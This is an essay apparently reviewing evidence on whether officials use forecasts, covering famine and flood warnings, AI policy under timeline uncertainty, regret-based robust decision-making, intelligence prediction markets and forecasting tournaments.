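Suppose that forecasters correctly give each of ten floods a 30% chance, and that a government builds defences that work every time. The defences prevent about three disasters, but the public sees ten expensive projects and no floods. Anyone who scored the forecasts without allowing for the defences would conclude that the forecasters should have said 0%, and might trust them less next time.

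This makes the official's position worse than the table above shows. In the table, she loses nothing if she acts and a disaster really was on the way. If nobody can tell that it was, she loses 5 for acting in either case, and her threshold rises from 5/13 to 5/8, or about 0.63. The better the protection works, the less likely people are to know that a disaster was coming, because partial protection leaves some damage for them to see.

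The absence of a disaster doesn't show that officials prevented one. Swine flu didn't spread among unvaccinated people in the months before the vaccination programme began, so the vaccine doesn't explain why there was no epidemic. Officials can also overstate what they prevented. After the attacks of September 2001, American food aid to Afghanistan rose sharply and the head of the US aid agency announced that famine had been averted, but Bailey says it is still unclear whether a famine was ever possible.

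In Sudan in 1990–91, by contrast, forecasters' warnings of "megadeaths" went largely unheeded, and the relief operation fell far short of its target. Fewer people died than predicted, and donors felt misled. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues think people had exaggerated the danger because donors responded only to crises. Meanwhile, the shortage of relief left people in Sudan less able to feed themselves and more vulnerable to the next drought.

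Comparisons can help separate these cases. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the average effect of new flood defences by comparing many counties over time, even though nobody in a single county could say which flood its defences had stopped. Bailey would like forecasters to estimate how many people would die or be malnourished without early action, so that donors can compare the outcome with that estimate. That would give officials some evidence of success, although they would have to persuade people to believe a forecast about something that never happened.

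### Early action on AI

The same incentives probably apply to much of AI policy. A safety rule for advanced models imposes immediate costs on a few companies, which know they will bear them, and spreads its benefits over many people who may never notice them. For example, a rule might cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million households an average of $20 each in losses from cyberattacks, for a total cost of $1 billion and total savings of $2 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions lobbying against the rule, but saving $20 would give hardly any household enough reason to spend an afternoon lobbying for it.

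Lobbying can also change the penalties the official faces. If the companies' complaints raised her penalty for a needless rule from 5 to 12, her threshold would rise from 0.38 to 0.60. The companies may be right that the rule is bad, and some companies lobby for rules, as Anthropic did when it asked for tighter export controls on chips. Long lead times also make delay safer for her. If there is an even chance that she will have moved on before anyone looks for someone to blame, her expected penalty for a missed disaster falls from 8 to 4, and her threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.56.

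Rivalry between states would discourage safety rules even if every official cared only about her country. Suppose that two countries would each lose 100 in an AI disaster, that a country loses 10 by adopting a safety rule, and that each country's rule cuts the chance of disaster by 8 percentage points. If both adopt the rule, each loses 10 and avoids an expected loss of 16. But a country's own rule saves it only 8, whatever the other country does, which is less than the 10 it loses by adopting the rule. Each therefore has a reason to leave the rule to the other, as Bailey's donors did with early aid, and both end up worse off than if both had adopted it. Fear of falling behind in AI would increase the expected loss from adopting the rule. A better forecast would solve this only if it showed that the danger was much greater or led the two countries to reach an agreement.

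Famine and AI also differ in ways that could make early action on AI easier. Unlike hungry people in the Horn of Africa, who can't vote out a European minister, workers who lose their jobs to AI can vote out their own government. If American voters mainly reward direct payments, an allowance for people in retraining might be more popular than a new laboratory for testing models. But the labour official wants to spend the money before most of these workers know they will need it.

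### When caution is good judgement

An official who ignores a forecast that gives an event a 30% chance may be protecting her career, or she may have good reason not to trust the forecast. If the real chance is only 8%, waiting is also the right choice for the public. Even an accurate forecast may not justify acting. Bailey's figures for Wajir imply that a donor who counts only money should wait when the chance is 25%.

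Money spent early also can't be spent on other emergencies. An aid worker told Bailey that the map of Somalia "is painted red every year", and a donor that funded a response to every such warning would soon have little left for anywhere else. Bailey accepts that officials should answer for how they spend taxpayers' money. Too much protection from blame could make them careless, and early action can injure people as well as waste money, as the swine flu programme did.

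The famine research may understate how often officials are right to wait. Buchanan-Smith and Davies studied a year of widespread drought, and Bailey started from crises that donors had failed to prevent. Officials who waited look foolish in such cases because the disaster came. A fairer test would count every warning, including those that officials ignored without harm. Bailey says famine warning systems have a good record of predicting crises, which partly answers the objection for famine. Forecasters of AGI have no such record, so an official has more reason to doubt them than a donor had to doubt a famine warning in 2011.

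It is sometimes possible to tell caution from evasion. Russell Alexander, one of the vaccine advisers in 1976, asked in effect what evidence would make the government change course, and to what. An official who wants more data before acting on AI should be able to answer the same question. If she can name a test result or a level of job losses that would change her decision, and there would still be time to act on it, she has a good reason to wait. If no result would change her mind, the request for data is probably a way to avoid deciding. An official who rejects a forecast of 30% as weak also still has to estimate the probability herself, and if her estimate is 15%, it is above the public's threshold.

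## The view that policy should not depend on forecasts

Some people think officials should choose AI policies that do tolerably well whether powerful AI comes soon, late or never. Cities can prepare for earthquakes in this way. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will hit a particular city, but the city can enforce building codes, restrict construction near a fault and rehearse its emergency plans, and these measures help whenever the earthquake comes. If the same approach works for AI, a ministry that ignores forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive may not be making a mistake.

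People who favour robust policies distrust forecasts, but they want the state to act now, on measures that don't depend on predicting dates accurately. Others who distrust forecasts want to wait for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes opponents of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, who said that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models and that policy had to rest on such evidence.

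### Prediction in climate and hazard policy

The argument comes from research on natural hazards and the environment. In *Prediction in science and policy* (1999), Sarewitz and Pielke distinguish general knowledge about the future from prediction. For example, we know that floods are more likely on flood plains than on hillsides. A prediction would specify which flood plain will flood, on what day and how badly. General knowledge is enough to justify a rule against building on flood plains.

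Sarewitz and Pielke accept that short-term forecasts of floods and hurricanes help emergency services. But they say that predictions of slower and more complicated processes, such as acid rain, energy demand or the behaviour of buried radioactive waste, have rarely helped to resolve a policy debate. They add that few people had evaluated this systematically, so the claim is their judgement as experienced observers rather than a count of cases.

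Sarewitz and Pielke also think research on prediction can become a substitute for decisions. By 1998 Congress had given more than $13 billion to a research programme aimed mainly at predicting climate change. Scientists got funding, and politicians could present the research as action while they put off anything controversial. Sarewitz and Pielke thought significant cuts in greenhouse gas emissions were already technologically feasible, but that a dispute over the predicted effects was delaying them. They developed the argument with Radford Byerly in *Prediction* (2000), a collection with ten case studies on subjects from asteroids to nuclear waste.

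A decade later, some climate scientists were asking for computers a thousand times more powerful to make better local predictions. Dessai, Hulme and colleagues (2009), in *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?*, replied that society can and must adapt without accurate and precise predictions. In a book chapter from the same year, excerpted in Pielke's (2009) blog post *Climate Models are the Answer*, they warned that overprecise predictions can lead to bad decisions. A town that builds a sea wall for exactly the rise in sea level that a model predicts may be worse off than one that knows the model could be wrong. More research may not help the town much either, and according to Columbia University's summary of this debate, *The Need for Climate Projections in Adaptation*, it could even make the predictions more uncertain.

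### Robust decision-making

The usual way to use a forecast is to predict first and then choose the best action for the predicted future. Robust decision-making reverses the order. As Weaver explains in *Climate related Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, planners begin with the decision and how it might fail, and only then ask which futures matter. Suppose that a town is worried about running out of water. Its planners could proceed as follows:

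1. They list the options, such as enlarging the reservoir, repairing leaky pipes or doing nothing.
2. They ask what would make each option fail. Pipe repairs might not save enough water in a drought of more than three years, and a larger reservoir would be a waste of money if the population fell.
3. They choose futures that test these weaknesses. They need to include long droughts and a shrinking town, but they can ignore differences in climate that would not change how any option performs.
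4. They work out what each option would cost in every one of these futures. With a computer model, there could be thousands.
5. They look for the conditions in which the better options still fail, and try to improve them. For example, the town could repair the pipes now and buy the land for a reservoir in case it needs one.
6. They choose an option that does acceptably in all or nearly all of the futures.

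The planners don't have to agree on the probability of a long drought before they start. If the last two options fail in different futures, the planners may have to ask which future is more likely, but by then they know which forecast they need.

### A regret table for AI

One way to decide whether an option is "acceptable" is to measure its *regret*, which is its cost in a given future minus the cost of the best option in that future. Suppose a government can impose strict rules on AI now, build state capacity (staff who can test models, track their progress and respond to incidents), or wait. The costs below are invented and include both the policy and any harm it fails to prevent.

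| Policy | Cost if powerful AI comes early | Cost if it comes late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Build state capacity | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If powerful AI comes early, strict rules are the best policy, with a loss of 20. Waiting would lead to a loss of 100, so the government's regret would be 80. Building capacity is never the best policy, but the regret from choosing it is never more than 10. An official who wants to keep her largest regret as small as possible would therefore build capacity.

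She would usually make the same choice if she did use a forecast. If the probability that powerful AI comes early is *p*, the expected costs are:

- strict rules: 20*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 20*p*
- capacity: 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 20*p*
- waiting: 100*p*

Capacity is the cheapest option whenever *p* is between 12.5% and 75%. If one forecaster said 20% and another said 70%, the official could start hiring without waiting for them to agree. This is probably the best argument for the view.

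Outside that range, ignoring the forecast substantially raises the expected cost. At a probability of 1%, the expected cost is 10.2 for capacity and 1 for waiting, but the regret table still leads to choosing capacity because it contains no probabilities.

Different losses would also change the answer. If strict rules caused a loss of 5 instead of 40 when AI comes late, their largest regret would be 5 and the government should choose them. If waiting caused a loss of only 25 when AI comes early, its largest regret would be 5 and the government should wait. Many disputes about AI policy are about these figures, which are no easier to estimate than dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that the losses from premature regulation include research that is never pursued, which nobody can count.

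### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument of this kind about AI is the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to build products with it and reorganise their work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject using probability estimates to set policy on catastrophic risks. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people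 can reject. By that standard, a government could fund defences against AI-assisted attacks because of a disputed forecast, but it would need a better justification for requiring developers to get a licence.

They want officials to prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means acting beforehand to limit the damage from shocks. Some of the measures are general, such as protecting the free press. Others build knowledge and expertise, for instance by hiring technical staff in government or requiring developers to be more transparent. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers are more direct defences. They call all of these "no regret" policies, which is a slight exaggeration, since money spent on them can't be spent on anything else.

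Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They restated this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They say that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay access by at most a few months, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. Resilience doesn't depend on one barrier. For example, screening customers' orders for synthetic biology products also hinders terrorists who have never used AI.

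Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, defenders responded mainly by improving software, paying people to report flaws and automating the search for bugs. The automated tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defence. The precedent is useful, but relying on it requires a forecast that more capable AI will also favour defenders, or that defenders can adapt quickly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. They also accept that giving defenders more time before a model's release could help, and a few months might matter a great deal to a hospital that has to replace its software.

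The critique *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal. Support from people with opposite forecasts is a good sign for a policy. But the agreement may be limited, since the critique also says the United States and its allies should keep control over the technology's direction, which could require restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

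### Sorting policies by how much they depend on dates

RAND's review, which appeared in April 2026, is less committed to slow change. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI forecasts as military planners treat scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, the authors sort policies by how far each depends on when it arrives:

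| Policy | Dependence on dates | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, model testing, tracking of trends, international forums | Low | Now |
| Support for research, computing and training | Low | Continuously |
| Security measures against dangerous capabilities | Some | When a model demonstrates the capability, with testing ready beforehand |
| Help for displaced workers | Some | When job losses appear, with the machinery ready beforehand |
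| Strict safety requirements in the near term | High | Now, if AI will come early |
| Waiting to see what happens to jobs | High | Only if AI will come late |

The labour official could use this to divide her programme in two. Suppose legislation, course design and payment systems take five of its eight years and cost little compared with teaching people. She could do that work now and enrol people only when job losses appear. The programme would then reach full size three years after the first losses instead of eight. Workers would still go through three difficult years, but she could start spending without first choosing between 2030 and 2047.

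Sarma and colleagues still see a use for forecasts, because good indicators would help officials decide when to revisit policies that depend on dates. They are more doubtful about thresholds that trigger a response automatically. They also want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which requires someone to judge which timelines are plausible.

Their advice to support AI research whatever the timeline is less convincing. Even if that support is useful whenever powerful AI arrives, it could still be a bad idea if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, because that would leave less time for everything else in the table.

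### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Forecasts can also change the date they predict. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people to AI, which may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a baseline for planning, and companies came to believe they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

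Suppose forecasters expect mass job losses in 2036. The labour official starts her original eight-year programme in 2026, expecting to finish two years early. But investors read the same forecast and put more money into AI, and the losses come in 2033, a year before her programme ends. The forecast might have been accurate if nobody had published it.

Governments can also contribute to this process. Jim Mitre told RAND that an American effort to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project would make sense for someone concerned only with staying ahead, but that it might spur China to race. A forecast that AGI is near could persuade both governments that they have no time to negotiate. Mitre also thought that a moratorium could let another country pull ahead, so responding to the forecast more cautiously has its own risks.

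This is a good reason to be careful about announcing a national strategy built around a date. It is a weaker reason for officials to ignore forecasts, because investors and rival governments will read them anyway, and officials who don't may be the last to learn that others have sped up.

### Choices with no middle option

Some decisions can't be made robust. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) give the example of a new irrigation system, which is worth buying if recent dry weather is going to continue but not if it was just bad luck. A farmer who bought half a system might spend the money and still not have enough water. When a plan is expensive to change, knowing where the climate is heading helps a lot.

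Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one such choice in AI, whether to restrict open models. They favour open models because these spread power and help defenders, but they admit that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restrictions have the opposite advantages and drawbacks. They think compromise is unlikely to work, so they recommend supporting openness cautiously while being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can stop the next release, but it has to decide about each one beforehand, based partly on what it expects people to do with the model.

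One reply is that many choices that seem all-or-nothing can be broken into smaller ones. The farmer could lease equipment for two seasons, and a developer could give defenders access to a model for several months before releasing it to everyone. This works only if the delay does little harm and people learn something from it.

### Forecasts hidden in the scenarios

Another objection is that officials who say they don't use forecasts use them without noticing. Ascher, writing for the National Academies in 2005, argued that even managers who adapt as they go must project the likely results of each option, because otherwise they have no basis for choosing a new course.

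Choosing which futures to include also involves forecasting. The regret table has only two, early and late. Suppose the official adds a third, in which powerful AI arrives before she has finished building capacity. In that future, the losses are 30 for strict rules, 95 for capacity and 100 for waiting. The regret for capacity is now 65, while the largest regret for strict rules is still 40, so strict rules are the better choice by this measure. She could leave out the third future because she thinks it very unlikely, but then she is relying on a forecast. Leaving an immediate plateau out of the British scenarios was a similar judgement. *Radical Optionality*, an essay in favour of building government capacity under uncertainty, is more explicit about its forecast. Its first listed assumption is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.

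Defenders of robust policies can concede all of this and still reasonably reply that they need a much less precise forecast than a date. In the original table, the official only has to believe that the chance of an early arrival is between 12.5% and 75%, which many people who disagree about AI could accept. A more accurate version of the view is that policy should depend on forecasts as little as possible, and that officials should write down the forecasts they can't avoid.

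### Capacity that comes too late

Governments also build capacity slowly. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They say the American government is bad at this, and that restricting a few companies is tempting partly because the president can do it alone. Resilience is also a form of preparedness, which American voters have tended not to reward.

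Sarma and colleagues reply that governments should start immediately and put the quickest measures first. Another reply, drawn from the robust method, is to improve the option that failed. Suppose the official builds capacity and imposes a few narrow rules that expire after three years unless the legislature renews them. If this package costs 45 when AI arrives before the capacity is ready, 30 when it comes early and 25 when it comes late, the regrets are 15, 10 and 25. The largest of these, 25, is lower than the 40 for strict rules.

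A package with losses that low may be difficult to design. Narrow rules might miss the danger, and companies that have paid to comply may lobby to keep rules that burden their smaller competitors. If the rules became permanent and increased the loss in the late-arrival case from 25 to 45, the package would do worse than strict rules.

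## Whether accuracy or fit does more to get forecasts used

If a ministry could pay for only one improvement to the forecasts it receives, someone who holds the trust view would pay forecasters to build a published track record, while someone who holds the fit view would pay them to work out with the labour official which questions bear on her retraining programme. To test which works better, researchers would ideally give some officials forecasts with a proven record, others forecasts tailored to their decisions, a third group both and a fourth neither, then see whose decisions changed.

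Few studies have varied forecasts and then measured whether officials used them in real decisions. Some have measured whether officials used real forecasts, but the researchers had no control over what those forecasts were like. Others have varied the forecasts or how people received them, but tested them on students or imaginary decisions.

### A prediction market that analysts rarely cited

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where participants traded shares using points. A share might pay 100 points if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a given date, and a price of 60 points would imply about a 60% chance of a test. The market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

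Hardly any of these forecasts reached the agencies' reports. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals. One estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the prediction market. None knew of any attempt to use forecasts from IARPA's tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won, in a finished report.

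The agencies had paid for forecasts that are usually described as more accurate than the agencies' own reports, but their analysts ignored the forecasts. This seems to count against the trust view.

But the evidence that the market was more accurate is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a comparison on 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the words implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and those inferred from the reports were 42 points away. Before reading each report, the analysts had made their own forecasts, each working alone. A later reanalysis found that the probabilities they inferred from the reports were strongly correlated with their own forecasts. It also found that the Brier scores of those forecasts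 did not differ significantly from the market's. The market may therefore have beaten a noisy interpretation of the reports rather than the judgement of the people who wrote them.

The count of citations is also only one person's estimate. That person thought analysts might have used the market more if its forecasts had been easier to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting their reasoning. The count would also miss an analyst who looked at the market, changed her mind and left it out of her report. Even so, 10 to 20 reports in a decade is so few that use of the market would still look rare if the true figure were several times higher.

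The market also lacked an owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over for a while and then returned it to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service fell outside its research mission. Ciocca and colleagues say this is common among American forecasting programmes. Many advanced the science without a particular user in mind, and officials found the benefit of a forecast harder to see than the benefit of a new aircraft. These explanations concern fit and bureaucracy, and would apply however accurate the forecasts were.

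### What the insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues identified five possible obstacles from earlier research and counted how many interviewees mentioned each. The last column of the table below shows roughly how the obstacles correspond to the views in the previous sections.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Typical complaint | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | Too little reason to act |
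| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on a bare probability | Poor fit |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | People don't know how accurate the forecasts are | Lack of trust |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform | Poor fit |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrust a method they can't follow | Lack of trust |

The gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The order of the top three means little, because only two more people chose fit than trust.

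Some interviewees complained forcefully about fit. One thought the designers had tried to make intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. By the cost-loss rule, that difference would change the decision of an official whose threshold is 30%, but not of one whose threshold is 10%.

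The evidence for the trust view is in one respect stronger than the table suggests. An analyst who had ignored the market explained that he "truly did not know it was valuable at all" and had taken its users for bored colleagues without a real job. He had never learned of the market's record, and a more accurate market would not have changed that. Another interviewee thought the agencies had started too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made such methods well known. If both interviewees are right, publicizing a good record could do more to get forecasts used than improving accuracy further.

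Samotin and colleagues conclude that policymakers' lack of interest was the most fundamental obstacle, but the remedy that interviewees proposed has little to do with fit. They wanted a senior "champion", such as an under-secretary who controls money and asks to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, which would give analysts a reason to include it. Neither the forecast's accuracy nor its bearing on any decision would have to change, so this is better evidence for the view that people need a reason to act.

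About 60% of interviewees also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One opponent feared that the requirement would only encourage box-ticking. It would raise the number of citations but make them a worse measure of whether the forecasts had influenced anyone.

The interviews have several weaknesses as a test:

- The main question was how to make sure that new forecasting programmes outlast the research stage. Samotin and colleagues inferred the causes of past failure mostly from people's ideas for future success.
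- Their coding was permissive. An answer counted towards an obstacle if any one of the three researchers thought it was related, and the average answer counted towards 1.8 of them.
- They found interviewees largely through earlier forecasting projects and personal contacts, so people who liked forecasting were probably overrepresented. Such people may prefer to blame bureaucracy than the forecasts.
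- Interviewees often explained why other people had not used the forecasts. A senior official's account of what analysts wanted may be no better than a researcher's account of whether officials read his work.

Ciocca and colleagues reported that most of their interviewees preferred percentages to phrases like "likely". The paper that found decision-makers lack interest in probabilities apparently draws on the same conversations, since both papers report 25 interviews and quote a remark about allies in almost the same words. The two findings are compatible, because an official can prefer "70%" to "likely" and still have no use for either. Asking people which format they like is therefore a poor way to find out whether they would use the forecast.

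The obstacle to using forecasts may also differ between fields. At a 2021 Perry World House colloquium, specialists in climate and security wanted better forecasts of what policies would do. Public health experts were fairly confident in their predictions of outbreaks but had more trouble communicating them to officials. The two groups would give a ministry different advice on how to spend its money.

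### Counting forecasters in Britain

Ciocca and colleagues present a British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a success that American agencies could learn from. The government created it in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. The Economist reported that in the platform's first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, using only public information. About 200 of them took part regularly. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023), the American programme that has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was about to ask its own forecasters the same questions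 on science and technology and compare the results.

These figures show that officials will make forecasts, but they don't measure whether ministers or their advisers used any. The American market did very well by the same measure. Its 4,300 participants made about 44 forecasts each over its lifetime, compared with about 8 each in Cosmic Bazaar's first year.

Participation could still matter in ways that citations don't measure. An official who has spent a year putting numbers on her own beliefs may read other people's forecasts more carefully, and officials from 41 departments could spread the habit. Testing this would require tracking participants after they return to their ordinary jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes something similar for American intelligence, with a formal process for policymakers to request forecasts and a review of how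 those forecasts affected their decisions. The earlier American programmes kept no such record, so anyone assessing their effect has to rely on one insider's memory of 10 or 20 reports.

### The Czech trial

A Czech forecasting tournament provides a better test of fit because the users chose the topics. Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran it for public bodies with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Almost all of the 54 questions came from work with 16 institutions and departments, on subjects such as the demand for teachers, the fading of Covid-19 and the housing of Ukrainian refugees. Each partner attended a workshop to turn its topic into questions. An average of 72 people forecast each question, and the partner received a written report with the probabilities and the reasoning.

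Fit does not seem to have been enough to get most of these partners to use their forecasts. In its final account, Czech Priorities reported that a handful had acted on them. The Slovak finance ministry had asked for the probabilities of extreme outcomes for the European economy, to check its own judgements. Another forecast fed into the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. Other partners claimed to have used the forecasts in their policymaking, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it. The organisers warned others to expect only about a quarter of promising contacts to stay until the end.

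A handful out of 16 may be a much better rate than the American market achieved, but the comparison isn't fair. The Czech organisers drew up next steps with their partners, held follow-up meetings and sometimes drafted emails for officials to forward to colleagues. This support may have helped get the forecasts used as much as the choice of questions did. The organisers were also judging their own project, and they had no comparison group of similar ministries that had received standard forecasts.

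Partners who picked a topic because it would be generally useful, or would support a case they were already making, usually lacked a strong enough reason to act on the result. The organisers therefore advise attaching forecasts to analysis that a ministry already has under way. Fit in this sense depends on timing as well as subject. The labour official would find a forecast of job losses relevant in any month, but she would be much more likely to use it while writing her programme's budget.

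Trust seems to have mattered less at first and more later. Officials were curious about who the forecasters were (mostly men in their thirties with degrees), but never turned the project down because of it. The organisers also brought in well-known experts, though they doubted that this did much to raise their partners' trust in the forecasts. The experts' names became important when a partner showed the report to another department that had no experience of forecasting. An official who commissions a forecast can learn how it was made, but colleagues who see only the result have to judge it by the names on the cover.

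Czech Priorities' most successful example was a forecast the ministries had not asked for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic, and the think tank used their answers to build two scenarios, one with 300,000 refugees and one with 500,000. Widely circulated estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, and more than 430,000 people eventually came. The scenarios went into a joint study of how to integrate the refugees, which several ministries used when they designed support for housing, schooling and work.

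The forecast turned out to be accurate, but the ministries could not have known this when they used the study. The study addressed a problem they were already dealing with, and its numbers were large enough to change the size of the response. This case favours fit only slightly, because nobody knows what the ministries would have done if the study had used the lower estimates or no forecast at all.

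The trial also showed that the two views conflict in a way a ministry can't solve by paying for both. Nearly every question would have been long-term if the organisers hadn't actively managed their partners. Officials wanted to know about the distant future because that was what their plans covered. But forecasters can't be scored on a question about 2035 until it resolves, so in the meantime it doesn't help them build a record or give them feedback to keep them interested. Weekly participation fell from about 160 people to about 40 over the six months, and the organisers thought unresolved questions were part of the reason.

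In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre, who has run workshops with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, similarly complains that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and too little time on whether it is the right one. This is testimony from someone who sells an alternative, but it matches the Czech experience.

### Words, percentages and error ranges

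An accurate and relevant forecast can still fail because of its wording. Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees what probability they would attach to "moderately likely". Most answers fell between 50% and 75%, with an average of about 56%. The official American standard for intelligence reports defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. An official who should act only above 70% can't tell from the word "likely" whether to act.

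Readers can disagree even more about the probability that a whole report implies. For 83 questions in the comparison with the prediction market, at least two experienced analysts read the same report and estimated the probability it implied. Their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of those questions, even though the reports were some of the agencies' best work.

Numerical probabilities don't necessarily lead to better decisions, and some analysts fear that precise figures make decision-makers overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to that fear, participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those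 who read verbal ones. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate.

These experiments are closer to policymaking than most of the evidence because the participants work in the field. The researchers changed only the form of the forecast, so the results show that form can change choices. But the decisions were hypothetical, and participants had to read the forecast, whereas real officials can leave it unread. The experiments also can't show whether the more cautious choices were better.

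A numerical forecast can mislead policymakers when forecasters leave out the uncertainty. In early 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would crest at 49 feet, and the city prepared defences that could handle 51 feet. In April the river rose to about 54 feet, went over the defences and drove most of the population from their homes. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver estimates from the service's earlier forecasts that the margin of error was about nine feet either way, which meant the city had about a 35% chance of flooding.

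The people of Grand Forks trusted the forecast so readily that they treated its single number as if it had no range around it. The forecast told them about the height of the river, which was what they needed to know, and it was no less accurate than the service's record should have led anyone to expect. The service could have given the city much more useful information, without improving its hydrology, by publishing the chance that the river would pass 51 feet. By the cost-loss rule, raising the defences would then have been worthwhile if the work cost less than 35% of the damage expected from a flood, assuming the higher defences held.

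Nobody can know whether the city would have built higher if it had seen the 35%, but a ministry that plans around "AGI in 2033" is in much the same position as a city that plans around 49 feet. The AI forecasters' range is far wider, and they have no equivalent of the Weather Service's record of past crests from which to calculate it.

### False alarms and trust

The best evidence that accuracy affects use comes from tornado warnings issued to the public, rather than forecasts for policymakers. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms, meaning warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and places, it found that where this share was one standard deviation higher,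 a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more.

The obvious explanation is that people who have sheltered from several tornadoes that never came take the next warning less seriously. If so, inaccuracy reduced use while relevance stayed constant, since a tornado warning is equally relevant in Kansas and Tennessee. However, Simmons and Sutter inferred this from casualties and did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms could differ in some way that isn't in the data, such as how easily people can see a storm coming.

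The finding also depends on conditions that officials who use AI forecasts do not have. A household in a tornado area may hear many warnings, and it learns within the hour whether each was right, so it has enough experience to judge the forecaster. The labour official has perhaps one chance to respond to a forecast of mass job losses, and she will not learn for years whether it was correct. An accurate AI forecaster may therefore gain less from her accuracy than the Weather Service does, at least until officials have noticed many of her short-term forecasts.

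False alarms could still hurt AI forecasters. If officials remember a prediction that didn't come true by 2027 as a false alarm, they may discount the next one, even if it comes from a different forecaster using a different method. Tornado warnings come from a single service, so people at least blame the right forecaster for a false alarm.

### What contact with scientists changes

Dilling and Lemos linked the successful use of climate forecasts to contact with scientists, but users who already wanted the forecasts may have sought out that contact. Experiments can test whether the contact itself increases use.

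Lemos, Wolske and colleagues ran two studies for *The Closer, the Better?* (2019). In the first, 46 graduate students in environmental subjects and urban planning at the University of Michigan learned to use an online tool that helps cities plan for climate change. The researchers randomly assigned the students to a meeting with a scientist, a live webinar, or written instructions and videos that they worked through alone. All of them then took a quiz and rated the information.

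Results did not differ significantly between the meeting and the webinar, so the researchers combined the two groups. Students who had dealt with a scientist answered about 17.1 of 19 questions correctly, compared with 15.8 for those who had worked alone. Those who had dealt with a scientist also found the tool easier to learn and wanted less further guidance. But they did not find the climate data more credible, or think it less risky for a city to base decisions on the data.

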